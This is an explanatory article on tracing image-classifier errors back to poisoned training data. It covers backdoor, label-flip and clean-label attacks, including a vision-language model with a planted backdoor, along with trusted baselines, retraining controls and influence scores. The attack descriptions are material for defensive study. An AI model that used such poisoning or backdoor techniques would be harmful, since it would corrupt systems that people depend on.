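# Tracing a Classifier's Error Back to Its Training Data

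## How training data can make a classifier fail

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of traffic sign in a photograph. Engineers gather thousands or millions of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. When the trained classifier makes a strange mistake, a small group of those examples may be the cause. Finding that group is a branch of digital forensics, which traces attacks on computer systems back to their source.

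Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, deliberately caused such a mistake by tampering with the training data of a network that recognises US traffic signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary photographs the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on untampered data, so a routine test would not have revealed the tampering. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and rose on warning signs, but an owner could notice that drop only by comparing the network with a trusted model that the tampered data had not shaped.

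An audit starts with an error event, which consists of the photograph and the wrong label. The deployed model, F, is the classifier in use.

### What training does to the weights

A neural network turns an input into a probability for each label through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in those calculations.

To set them, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given sample. That measure is the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the sample's label. If the label gets 95%, the loss is 0.05. If it gets 5%, the loss is 3.0. Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over all n samples as small as possible:

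θ* = arg min (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a sample's input and yᵢ is its label. The formula does not distinguish true labels from false ones, so the procedure fits both.

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps. Each step takes a few samples and computes the gradient of their loss, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that samples the network currently gets wrong tend to produce larger gradients. A few such samples can therefore affect the weights more than their number suggests.

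Inspecting a finished model doesn't reveal what a given sample did, because one training step can change all the weights, the next step starts from the changed weights, and training goes on for many thousands of steps. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compares the result to what investigators of computer intrusions call dependency explosion, because every sample may have contributed to every output. Attacks also tend to work through a group of samples, and part of the group may have no visible effect alone. Testing every possible group in a set of 50,000 samples would take 2^50,000 training runs.

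All the layers of a network except the last convert the input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has detected in it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a network that uses 2,048 numbers per picture. Inputs that the network treats as similar have feature vectors that lie close together, and the last layer divides the space of feature vectors among the labels. Developers often take the earlier layers from someone else's trained model and train only the last one, which makes some attacks much easier.

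### Three forms of poisoning

Data poisoning means changing or adding training samples so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains that many organisations cannot afford to collect and label all their data themselves, so they take samples from outside sources, which gives attackers an opportunity. The training set then contains trusted data T, whose origin and labels somebody has checked, and untrusted data U, whose origin and labels nobody has checked. Adding poisoned samples to U can be cheap. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to.

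Some poisoning makes a model perform badly overall. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. The forms that require an investigation are harder to notice, and researchers mostly study them on two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, such as truck, bird and frog. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

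**Backdoors with changed labels.** A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a classifier give a label chosen by an attacker to any input containing a certain signal, called the trigger. In the simplest version, the attacker adds pictures containing the trigger to the training set and gives them that label, whatever they show. The stop sign with the yellow square is an example. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 added pictures were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. An accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor because no test picture contains the trigger.

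Planted pictures of this kind are obvious to anyone who checks them, since a truck labeled "bird" is clearly an error. A newer variant, FLIP, is harder to see because it changes only labels, not pictures. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) used it to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, and F then classified 99.7% of the truck pictures containing the trigger as deer. The trigger appears nowhere in the training set, so searching for odd-looking pictures would find nothing. The attack lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%, but again, only someone who knew what accuracy to expect would have been alarmed.

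In a **clean-label backdoor** attack, every planted sample keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker alters pictures of birds slightly, so that they are harder to classify but still look like birds, and adds a small pattern in the corner. The label stays "bird", but training on these pictures makes the classifier call other things birds when the pattern is present. Adding the pattern to ordinary bird pictures mostly fails, because the classifier can recognize the birds without learning the pattern. With 75 altered pictures, Tsipras and colleagues got the wrong label on more than half of the test pictures with the pattern, for half of the ten classes. Test accuracy stayed normal. During training, the loss on the planted pictures was low with the pattern and high without it, so the classifier was relying on the pattern and had learned little about the birds.

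The attack has since become stronger. Han and colleagues ran four recent clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 500 planted pictures, or 1% of the training set. Without a defence, the classifiers gave 90% to 94% of triggered pictures the attacker's label, while their accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 95%.

**Clean-label attacks on a single unmodified input.** These attacks use no trigger. The attacker picks one input in advance, and after training F mislabels it even though nobody has altered it. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a model that tells dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each aimed at a different photograph, and planted one picture in the training data each time. The model mislabeled the target photograph in every trial, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points.

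That setting favoured the attacker because only the last layer was trained, and it had more weights than there were samples, so it could fit every sample, including the planted one. When the same group trained all the layers of a CIFAR-10 model, they needed about 50 planted pictures to succeed 60% of the time. Later attacks have closed much of the gap. Han and colleagues tested attacks with 500 planted pictures on models trained from scratch. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 20 out of 20 trials, depending on how much the attacker could alter each picture.

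An accuracy test is very unlikely to detect this kind of attack. One extra mistake among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the attacked input may not be in the test set at all. Inspecting the training pictures by eye doesn't help much either. In an experiment that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators examined samples produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the planted samples whose labels were correct.

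### What an investigator holds after an error

Once F has made its mistake, an investigator has new evidence. Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator has the exact input, the wrong label, the model with all its weights, the training procedure, and the complete training set. They don't assume that the investigator knows the type of attack or the number of planted samples, but they do assume that the attacker controls at most half of the data.

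Some owners can also use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses them in federated learning, where many participants train one model together without pooling their data. The central server stores the model and the participants' updates from selected rounds, then searches these records after a misclassification.

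People who screen data before training have far less information than someone investigating a known error. Dey and Islam describe the case with the least: the defender sees pictures and labels, has no checked subset, does not know whether an attack took place, and gets one chance to delete whatever looks suspicious. This defender needs a general theory of what planted samples look like, and attackers can design around it. The investigator only has to ask which samples made F give this label to this input, and can test a proposed answer against that prediction. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) notes that knowing which input was attacked also helps analysts reason about who attacked it.

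Screening still has the advantage that it can prevent the harm, whereas an audit begins only after at least one error has happened. But an attacker who breaks into the server between screening and training avoids the screen. Shan and colleagues use this case to argue that owners need both screening and audits.

Screening and investigating also differ in which mistakes are acceptable. Someone screening training data can accept losing some harmless pictures. An investigator who flags harmless samples may accuse an innocent supplier, so Shan and colleagues make few false alarms their top requirement and accept a slower search in return. The investigator also has to allow for errors that no attacker caused, since a weak model makes many mistakes without any tampering.

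### How researchers score attacks and searches

Attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that F gives the attacker's label. For a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to test pictures from outside the attacker's class and count how many F gives that label. In one of the 2026 experiments, it did so for 8,208 of 9,000 pictures, or 91.2%. For an attack on a single input, they repeat the whole experiment with different targets, so 19 successes in 20 trials would be a rate of 95%. The rate can be above zero even for a model that hasn't been poisoned. Dey and Islam found that a network trained with entirely correct labels still classified 6.1% of dog pictures with the trigger as cats, because it confuses some dogs and cats even without the trigger.

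Han and colleagues compared their screening method, SAGE, with three others against an attack on single CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker had planted 500 samples, and SAGE flagged 896.9 on average, of which 480.4 were planted. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that were planted, was therefore 480.4 / 896.9 = 54%, and its recall, the share of planted samples that were flagged, was 480.4 / 500 = 96%.

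| Screening method | Samples flagged | Planted among them | Precision | Recall | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 896.9 | 480.4 | 54% | 96% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225.3 | 39.0 | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 50.6 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174.2 | 59.5 | 0.3% | 12% | 5% |

Unlike the other methods, SAGE had a set of 22 checked samples, including two known to be planted. EPIC stopped the attack equally often, but it discarded 40% of the training set and missed most of the planted samples, so its list would be useless to an investigator.

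The Deep k-NN row is harder to explain. The defense left 461 planted samples in place, yet the attack failed in 18 of 20 trials. The retrained model was also about five percentage points less accurate than the undefended one, and removing 225 of 50,000 pictures should not cause that large a drop. Something else about the retraining probably differed too, so success rates like these are weak evidence about which samples made the attack work.

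Many methods rank the samples from most to least suspicious and let the user decide where to stop. Plotting precision against recall at every stopping point gives a curve, and the area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the ranking in one number. For example, if there are two planted samples and they rank first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first planted sample and 2/3 at the second, and the area is roughly their average, 0.83. A random ranking scores about the fraction of samples that are planted, so 0.03 if 3% are planted.

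Papers often report a different area, AUROC, which is the chance that a random planted sample ranks above a random clean one. It makes a search for rare samples look more successful than it is. One method that Dey and Islam tested had an AUROC of 0.967 but an AUPRC of 0.35 for the same ranking. An AUROC of 0.967 means that the average planted sample ranked behind 3.3% of the 48,500 clean samples, or about 1,600 pictures.

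The choice of measure can change which method looks better. On the same data, Dey and Islam used two other methods to delete 2,728 pictures each and then retrained F. The method with the slightly higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951) had about half the AUPRC (0.353 against 0.727), and it left the attack success rate at 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the other method. AUPRC was the better guide in this comparison, but a higher AUPRC doesn't always mean a lower attack success rate. A close variant of the second method had a lower AUPRC (0.673) and left a slightly lower attack success rate (23.0%).

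## The trusted baseline and what a disagreement with it shows

An error event shows what F did with one input, but not what F would have done without the untrusted data U. To find out, an investigator compares F with a trusted baseline, B, a model that U did not influence. In the simplest arrangement, engineers train F on both U and the trusted data T, train B in the same way on T alone, and give both models the input from the error event.

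*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) gave an early statement of this comparison. CalTrain is a system that lets several parties train one classifier without showing each other their data. The paper describes two classifiers, one trained only on normal samples and one trained on those samples plus some planted ones. The clean classifier gives an attack input the expected label, and the poisoned one gives it a different label. The investigator then looks for training samples that have the different label and resemble the input. CalTrain doesn't actually train the clean classifier, and it measures resemblance with the poisoned classifier's feature vectors.

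### Measuring the difference

A discrepancy is a difference between F and B on the same input. The simplest measure compares labels: it is 1 if the two models give the input different labels and 0 if they give it the same one. A finer measure compares losses. For an input x with correct label y,

D(x, y) = L(x, y, θ_F) − L(x, y, θ_B) = ln [p_B(y) / p_F(y)]

Here θ_F and θ_B are the two models' weights, and p_F(y) and p_B(y) are the probabilities they give to the correct label. The second form follows because cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that probability. If B gives "stop sign" 90% and F gives it 4%, the losses are 0.11 and 3.22, and D is 3.11. A person has to supply the correct label, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

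The loss also reflects changes that don't alter the predicted label. If B gives "cat" 95% and F gives it 55%, both models label the picture correctly, but D is 0.55. However, a model that has trained for longer may be more confident about everything, so a value of D means little until the investigator knows how large D usually is on ordinary inputs.

With labels alone, an input can have four outcomes: both models are right, both are wrong, only F is wrong, or only B is wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used this division in *Positive-Congruent Training* to study what happens when a new classifier replaces an old one. They compared two ImageNet classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the held-out pictures, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If exactly one classifier was right in each of those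 cases, and we call one classifier F and the other B, the shares are as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **F right** | 73.1% | 5.2% |
| **F wrong** | 5.2% | 16.5% |

When both models are right, there is no error to investigate. When both give the same wrong label, the investigator doesn't need U to explain it. The picture may be hard, like the triggered dogs that even a cleanly trained network sometimes labelled "cat", or T may contain poison too. The wrong labels can also differ. If B labels a blurred truck "car" and F labels it "deer", U may well have changed the outcome even though B was also wrong, so an audit should record each model's label as well as whether it was right.

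Most of the cases in which only B is wrong are improvements that engineers hoped to get by adding U. The more of these cases there are, the less reliable B is as a guide to how a sound model would behave.

That leaves the inputs on which only F is wrong, which Yan and colleagues call negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures how common they are when a model has trained on more data than its predecessor, as F has compared with B:

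NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[B(xᵢ) = yᵢ and F(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The negative flip rate, NFR, is the share of N inputs that B labels correctly and F does not.

### From a disagreement to a cause

An investigator who finds such an input may want to argue like this:

1. F and B differ only in U.
2. On this input, B is right and F is wrong.
3. So something in U caused the error.

The argument doesn't hold, because training on the same data can produce a different model each time. The starting weights and the order of the samples are random. Neither classifier in the table was trained on U, yet 5.2% of the pictures would have looked like errors caused by U.

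*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, repeated the same training with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices, and took the spread of results as the variation to expect when nothing else changes. Any claimed effect has to be clearly larger than that spread. In this study, the spread was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

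Training several baselines helps because it reduces the influence of any one that is right by chance. Yan and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of many models cut negative flips from 6.44% to 1.70%, while the error rate fell much less, from about 30% to 26%. But they used averages for both of the models being compared. An investigator can't replace F with an average, because F is the model that made the mistake.

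The investigator can rerun F's training recipe. Suppose they train five models on T and U and five on T alone, each with a new seed, and count how many in each group give the input F's wrong label. If U makes no difference to this input, all ten models have the same probability p of giving that label. The chance that all five models with U give it and all five without U don't is p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 1 in 1,024, when p is one half. The investigator picked the input because F got it wrong, so the count has to exclude the original F.

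An attack that works in three training runs out of four would produce the error in all five new models only 24% of the time, so it is better to compare the two counts than to require a perfect split of five against none.

It also helps to know p for a given picture. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their seed, and recomputes every classifier's label for every test picture. Data like these show what share of ordinary runs get a picture wrong. An error on a picture that almost no run gets wrong deserves more suspicion than an error on one that a third of runs get wrong.

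**The size of T.** The argument also ignores the amount of data. B is trained on fewer samples than F, and extra samples change a model even when nobody has tampered with them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that updating a classifier by retraining it on the old and new data together leads to a high rate of negative flips. Nobody had attacked those models. U can also change the mix of labels. For example, adding many untampered truck pictures may push doubtful inputs towards "truck", even if no single picture causes the change.

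To control for training set size, engineers replace U with the same number of checked samples, in the same mix of labels, and train a second baseline on the result. If they don't have enough checked samples, they can instead train a version of F on a random draw from T and U combined that is the same size as T. This weakens any attack a little. If T has 40,000 samples and U has 10,000, of which 75 are planted, a random draw of 40,000 keeps about 60 of the planted ones.

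**Poison inside T.** If whoever checked T missed the planted samples, B has the same backdoor as F. Both models then give the wrong label, so they don't disagree, and the investigator may clear U for the wrong reason. Accidental errors in T do similar damage. When Gu and colleagues used CalTrain on a face recogniser, they inspected the 1,000 training pictures of one actor, A.J. Buckley, in a well-known public dataset. Only 49.7% showed Buckley, 24.3% apparently showed someone else, and the links to the rest were dead.

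An investigator can split T into separate parts and train a baseline on each, so that a planted group in one part affects only one baseline. But each baseline then has even less data, which worsens the problem of size. The alternative is to use a baseline from an entirely different source.

**Errors that need both T and U.** The same face recogniser gives an example. An attacker had planted training pictures with a trigger so that the model would label any face with the trigger as Buckley. The model gave that label to a picture of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson with the trigger. The nine training pictures with the closest feature vectors included planted ones and three mislabelled pictures of women that had been in the Buckley class from the start. Gu and colleagues concluded that both groups had caused the error, but they based this on closeness in feature space and didn't report retraining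 the model without either group.

Retraining could settle such a case. Call the suspicious samples in T the group G. Engineers train on four versions of the data and see which models make the error:

| Training data | U is enough | G is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and U | error | error | error |
| T without G, and U | error | no error | no error |
| T | no error | error | no error |
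| T without G | no error | no error | no error |

Comparing F with B covers only the rows "T and U" and "T". Those rows look the same whether U alone is enough to cause the error or both groups are needed. Removing U would have prevented the error in either case, but if both groups are needed, removing a few bad samples from T would have prevented it too.

Even a clean result from all these controls applies only to U as a whole. The effect may come from 75 planted pictures or from small contributions from thousands of ordinary ones, and comparing F with B doesn't distinguish the two.

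### How often the disagreement is planted

Planted errors are rare, and ordinary disagreements are not. Here is an invented example. A classifier handles 100,000 inputs. On 2,000 of them only F is wrong for ordinary reasons, and on another 9 only F is wrong because of planted samples. The share of these disagreements that is planted is

9 / (2,000 + 9) = 0.45%

The investigator would look into about 223 disagreements for each planted one. The figure of 2,000 is 2% of the inputs, which is not pessimistic, because Yan and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data disagreed on 5.2%.

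The ten new models from the retraining test greatly improve these odds, and engineers need to train them only once to test every input. Suppose 8 of the 9 planted errors pass. If all 2,000 ordinary errors came from chance, we would expect at most about 2 of them to pass, so 8 of the 10 remaining cases would be planted.

But some ordinary errors also come from U, for example from a supplier's honest labelling mistakes, and these pass the test just as planted ones do. Retraining can therefore rule out chance, but it can't show that anybody meant harm. If there are 100 of these ordinary errors, the planted share of what remains is 8 / 110, or about 7%.

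The starting odds that an error was planted also depend on how it was found. An error that somebody profited from is more likely to have been planted than one drawn at random from a log.

### Baselines trained for the same task

So far B has been a model trained on T alone, but investigators have other choices.

| Baseline | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on T alone | Same task, design and labels as F | Weak if T is small, and shares any poison in T |
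| Earlier release | Costs nothing to train | Differs from F in more than U |
| Pool of reference models | Shows how much clean models vary | Needs dozens of training runs |
| General vision-language model | Comes from other data and another developer | Often poor at specialised tasks |
| Frozen encoder | Has never received the labels under suspicion | Gives feature vectors, not answers |

An earlier release is the easiest baseline to get, provided that it came out before U arrived. But companies rarely change only the data between releases. When Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, the newer model still got about 3% of the pictures wrong that the older one had got right. A better design can therefore produce the same pattern that an auditor is looking for.

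A pool of reference models accounts for chance more directly. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training company to see whether the company adds a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model give a label of the attacker's choice to some unrelated kind of picture, without any trigger pattern. For example, a model for animals and vehicles might label fruit "horse".

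The authority knows the data and the recipe. It trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones, varying the seed, and the poisoned ones contain backdoors of its own making. It then measures how far the company's model lies from each clean model and takes the median distance. Above a certain threshold, it calls the model poisoned. It chooses the threshold that best separates the 28 models it trained itself, using Youden's J:

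J = (share of poisoned models caught) + (share of clean models cleared) − 1

Guessing gives a J of 0 and a perfect method gives 1.

Berta and colleagues tried several measures of distance between two models, including whether their labels differ, the cross-entropy between their output probabilities, and the angle between their logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). The angle between logits was the most reliable. With ordinary test pictures, it gave a J of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, judging 26 of 28 models correctly. None of those pictures were part of a backdoor, so the poisoning had also slightly shifted the models' scores on normal inputs. The result is rough because there were only 28 models, and the lower end of the 95% range for J was 0.58.

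Adding more models to the pool helped little once it had more than a few. The researchers estimate that the total computation is about a hundred times that of training one model, partly because their best results came from a slower training method that makes models less sensitive to small changes in the input.

The method did worse when the company tried to hide the backdoor by training its poisoned model to imitate a clean one's logits. On a mixture of plain and disguised backdoors, a pool of 180 models reached a J of only 0.48 with test pictures, and 0.72 with pictures the researchers had generated to bring out possible backdoors. Any departure from the recipe can also push a model past the threshold, so a company that trained for less time to save money could look like an attacker.

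This method assesses a whole model. Someone investigating an error event can use the same pool more simply, by giving the input to the 14 clean models and counting how many repeat F's mistake.

### What auditors find without an error event

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a comparison shows when nobody has seen the error. In a series of games, a red team trained pairs of similar models, with a hidden fault in one model of each pair, and a blue team had to identify the faulty one. Two of the rounds used CIFAR-10 classifiers.

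In one of these rounds, the red team added a small red triangle to 20% of the training pictures and labelled those pictures "truck". The two models in a pair differed by only 0.4% in accuracy on normal pictures, but the trigger worked about 90% of the time. The blue team had both models' weights but no picture with the triangle.

Its best method changed each pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss, then compared how the two models' losses responded. This picked the faulty model in 82% of cases. One of the red team's hints was that trucks made up 28% of the poisoned training data instead of 10%. When the blue team applied the method only to trucks, it picked the faulty model every time.

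The other methods did much worse:

- Comparing which pixels mattered most to each model's answer gave 11 correct answers out of 15. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.
- Comparing the two models' internal features gave 9 out of 15.
- Adding random noise to pictures and watching accuracy fall gave 58%. For this the blue team had trained a clean reference model of its own.
- Searching for internal changes that most altered each model's output gave 43% on 50 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

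The poor result with noise shows that, in addition to a trusted baseline, the auditor needs an input or a measure on which the two models differ.

In the other classifier round, the model that counted as faulty was an ordinary one, and the other model had extra training to resist small changes to the pixels. The pixel method was right every time, but it measures almost exactly what differed between the two models, so this result is weak evidence about poisoning.

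The blue team did not work out the hidden trigger in either round. An investigator with an error event starts from a much better position, because the input may contain the trigger and the wrong label provides the same information the blue team got from the hint about trucks.

### Baselines from outside

A baseline that another developer trained on other data avoids the problem of poison inside T. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system that uses a vision-language model as this baseline. Such a model has trained on huge numbers of pictures with text and can score how well a picture fits any class name. The main version of PRISM uses CLIP, a public vision-language model.

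For each input, PRISM takes the label that F gave, ŷ, and computes a margin from the vision-language model's scores S:

Δ = exp(S_ŷ − max S_i), where i runs over all the other labels

If the vision-language model scores F's label far below some other label, Δ is close to 0. PRISM accepts F's answer when Δ is above a threshold, and otherwise uses the vision-language model's answer. The threshold is about two standard deviations below the average for the class, with a correction for lopsided distributions, and PRISM updates it as inputs arrive. PRISM also averages the feature vectors of the inputs it has accepted for each class, and mixes a new input's similarity to that average into the scores.

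Against 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM cut the average attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. The outside model doesn't have to be good at the task. On German traffic signs, CLIP alone was right only 25.1% of the time, but PRISM still caught 96.3% of the successful attacks. PRISM also rejected 6.8% of the normal pictures that F had labelled correctly. That would be 6,800 false alarms in 100,000 such pictures, so the base-rate problem is even worse when PRISM is used as a standing alarm. An investigator who starts from a confirmed error avoids most of this problem.

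An outside baseline helps only if it doesn't share the fault. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has put a backdoor into the vision-language model as well:

| Backdoor in the vision-language model | Attack success with PRISM |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different label | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same label | 100% |

A second backdoor does no harm unless it matches the one in F, because otherwise the two models still disagree.

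They also tried a harder case with microscope pictures of tissue. CLIP was right on only 53.7% of these, so a hospital might prefer a specialist model such as QuiltNet, which scored 75.2%. The researchers planted the same backdoor in QuiltNet as in F. With this QuiltNet as the baseline, attack success was 98.4%, no better than the 98.3% for F without any audit. With CLIP as the baseline, attack success fell to 3.5%, but accuracy on normal pictures dropped from 98.7% to 87.9%. The best compromise was a chain in which CLIP checked QuiltNet and QuiltNet then checked F, which gave 4.5% attack success and 95.8% accuracy.

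Xu and colleagues argue that planting matching backdoors in two separately developed models is harder than any existing attack. That seems right for a widely used model like CLIP, but less certain for a specialist model from a small group. An attacker can also exploit a weakness already in the vision-language model. When the researchers wrote "Plane" in red in the corner of pictures, CLIP on its own labelled 60.1% of them as planes, and the attack still succeeded 15.6% of the time with PRISM in place.

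### Changing only the feature space

A baseline can be a frozen encoder, a network with fixed weights that outputs feature vectors instead of answers. Dey and Islam used DINOv2, a public encoder trained on pictures without labels, to look for the 1,500 labels that the FLIP attack had changed in CIFAR-10. Running all 50,000 pictures through it took about 8% of the time needed to train F once.

Their simplest test finds the 20 pictures whose feature vectors lie closest to a given picture's and counts how many have a different label. A picture of a dog mislabeled "cat" should have mostly pictures of dogs near it. They ran this test on several sets of feature vectors and changed nothing else. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

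| Source of the feature vectors | AUROC, dogs labelled "cat" | AUPRC, dogs labelled "cat" | AUPRC, trucks labelled "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, trained on the false labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Same design as F, trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

In F's own features the test was barely better than guessing. The network trained on correct labels is only a control, since a defender who had those labels would not need to search for false ones. It shows that the problem came from fitting the false labels, which moved the relabelled dogs in among the cats, and not from this type of network. F's loss on its training samples worked better than its features, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the same dogs, but was still well behind DINOv2.

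DINOv2 was well suited to CIFAR-10 because its training pictures came from the web and resemble those in CIFAR-10. It can sort CIFAR-10 pictures with 96.3% accuracy without any training on them. Dey and Islam didn't test it on medical scans or satellite pictures, where it may do much worse.

Trusted features are not better for every kind of search. Activation clustering splits all the training pictures with one label into two groups by their feature vectors. Among the pictures labelled "cat", it found the relabelled dogs with an AUROC of 0.903 in F's features and only 0.122 in DINOv2's. The relabelled dogs may form their own cluster in F's feature space, which would explain why activation clustering finds them there and the neighbour test does not. Their neighbours would also be labelled "cat", so the neighbour test would not flag them.

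This also helps to explain why CalTrain could search F's own features with some success. For a picture of Ridley Scott with the trigger, all nine of the closest training pictures were planted. CalTrain looked only among samples that carried the wrong label, which an investigator with an error event knows from the start. The investigator needs F's own features to find which samples F treats as similar to the input, but should use features learned without the false labels to decide whether a sample's label is false.

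## Measuring the responsibility of a single training example

Once a comparison with B has pointed to U, the investigator still has thousands of samples to choose from and needs to score each one by how the error event would have changed without it. Koh and Liang (2017) posed this question for modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and much of the later work starts from it.

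Let x be the input, ŷ the wrong label that F gave it, D the whole training set, and θ_D the weights that come from training on D. The responsibility of a sample z is

R(z) = L(x, ŷ, θ_D∖z) − L(x, ŷ, θ_D)

where D∖z is the training set without z. The loss here uses the wrong label, so R(z) is positive if removing z makes the model less confident in its mistake. Suppose F gives the wrong label 95%, and a model trained without z gives it 60%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and R(z) is 0.46. The second model still makes the mistake, but z clearly supported it. A negative R(z) means that z was pulling the model away from the mistake.

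The direct way to measure R(z) is to delete z and train again, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that training one small CIFAR-10 network takes three to five minutes on a fast graphics processor. Repeating that for each of 50,000 training examples would take between 104 and 174 days. Training is also random, so one run per example would not be enough.

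### Two copies of one planted picture

Even with unlimited computing power, the definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose an attacker plants two identical pictures and either one is enough to cause the error:

| Planted copies in the training set | Probability of the wrong label | Loss on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.051 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.062 |
| 0 | 5% | 2.996 |

Removing either copy raises the loss by only 0.011, so each has almost no responsibility under leave-one-out scoring, but removing both raises the loss by 2.945 and eliminates the error. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) make this objection to leave-one-out scores in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The problem matters for real attacks because a backdoor built from 75 similar pictures will probably survive the loss of any one of them, so an investigator who ruled out pictures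 with low scores would miss all 75.

The definition still works if z stands for a group of samples, but finding the right group to remove requires a search. Adding up the individual scores doesn't help, because here they total 0.022, while the pair's score is 2.945. The sum can also be too high. If the error needed both pictures, removing either one would prevent it, so each would get the full score.

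The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit more evenly. It averages a sample's effect over every possible order of adding the samples to the training set. Each copy then gets 1.47, and the two scores add up to 2.945. But an exact calculation requires training on every possible subset, so for a real training set it takes far more computation than leave-one-out retraining.

### Similar samples and responsible samples

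CalTrain requires less computation. It searches the training samples that have F's predicted label for those whose feature vectors are closest to the input's. CalTrain takes each vector from the layer just before the last, scales it to length 1 and stores it as a fingerprint. In the face recogniser that Gu and colleagues tested, each fingerprint had 2,622 numbers.

Suppose each fingerprint has two numbers and the input's fingerprint is (0.6, 0.8). A training sample at (0.8, 0.6) is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 away, and one at (1, 0) is 0.89 away, so the first sample ranks first. The search needs no gradients or retraining, and the owner can store the training samples' fingerprints before any error happens.

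But closeness doesn't measure how F would have behaved without the sample. Some sample is always closest, even when no sample in the training set caused the error. One of Gu and colleagues' test pictures showed A.J. Buckley himself with the trigger added. The model correctly labelled it "Buckley", and the nine closest training pictures were all ordinary photographs of him. Those pictures are reasonable matches, but removing any one of them would probably not have changed the label.

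A similarity score can also be wrong about whether a sample helps or harms a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and measured how the training pictures affected its answer for one particular 7. Many of the training 7s were harmful, but a similarity score based on pixels counted every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. The model treated the harmful 7s as so different from the test picture that learning to call them "7" made it less sure about that picture. This comparison used raw pixels and a linear model, so it isn't a direct test of CalTrain's fingerprints, which come from a trained network and work much better than pixels.

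### Influence functions

Koh and Liang wanted to estimate R(z) without retraining. They used influence functions, a technique from statistics that treats removing a sample as the end point of gradually reducing how much it counts. Add a small multiple ε of z's loss to the average that training minimises:

θ_ε = arg min (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

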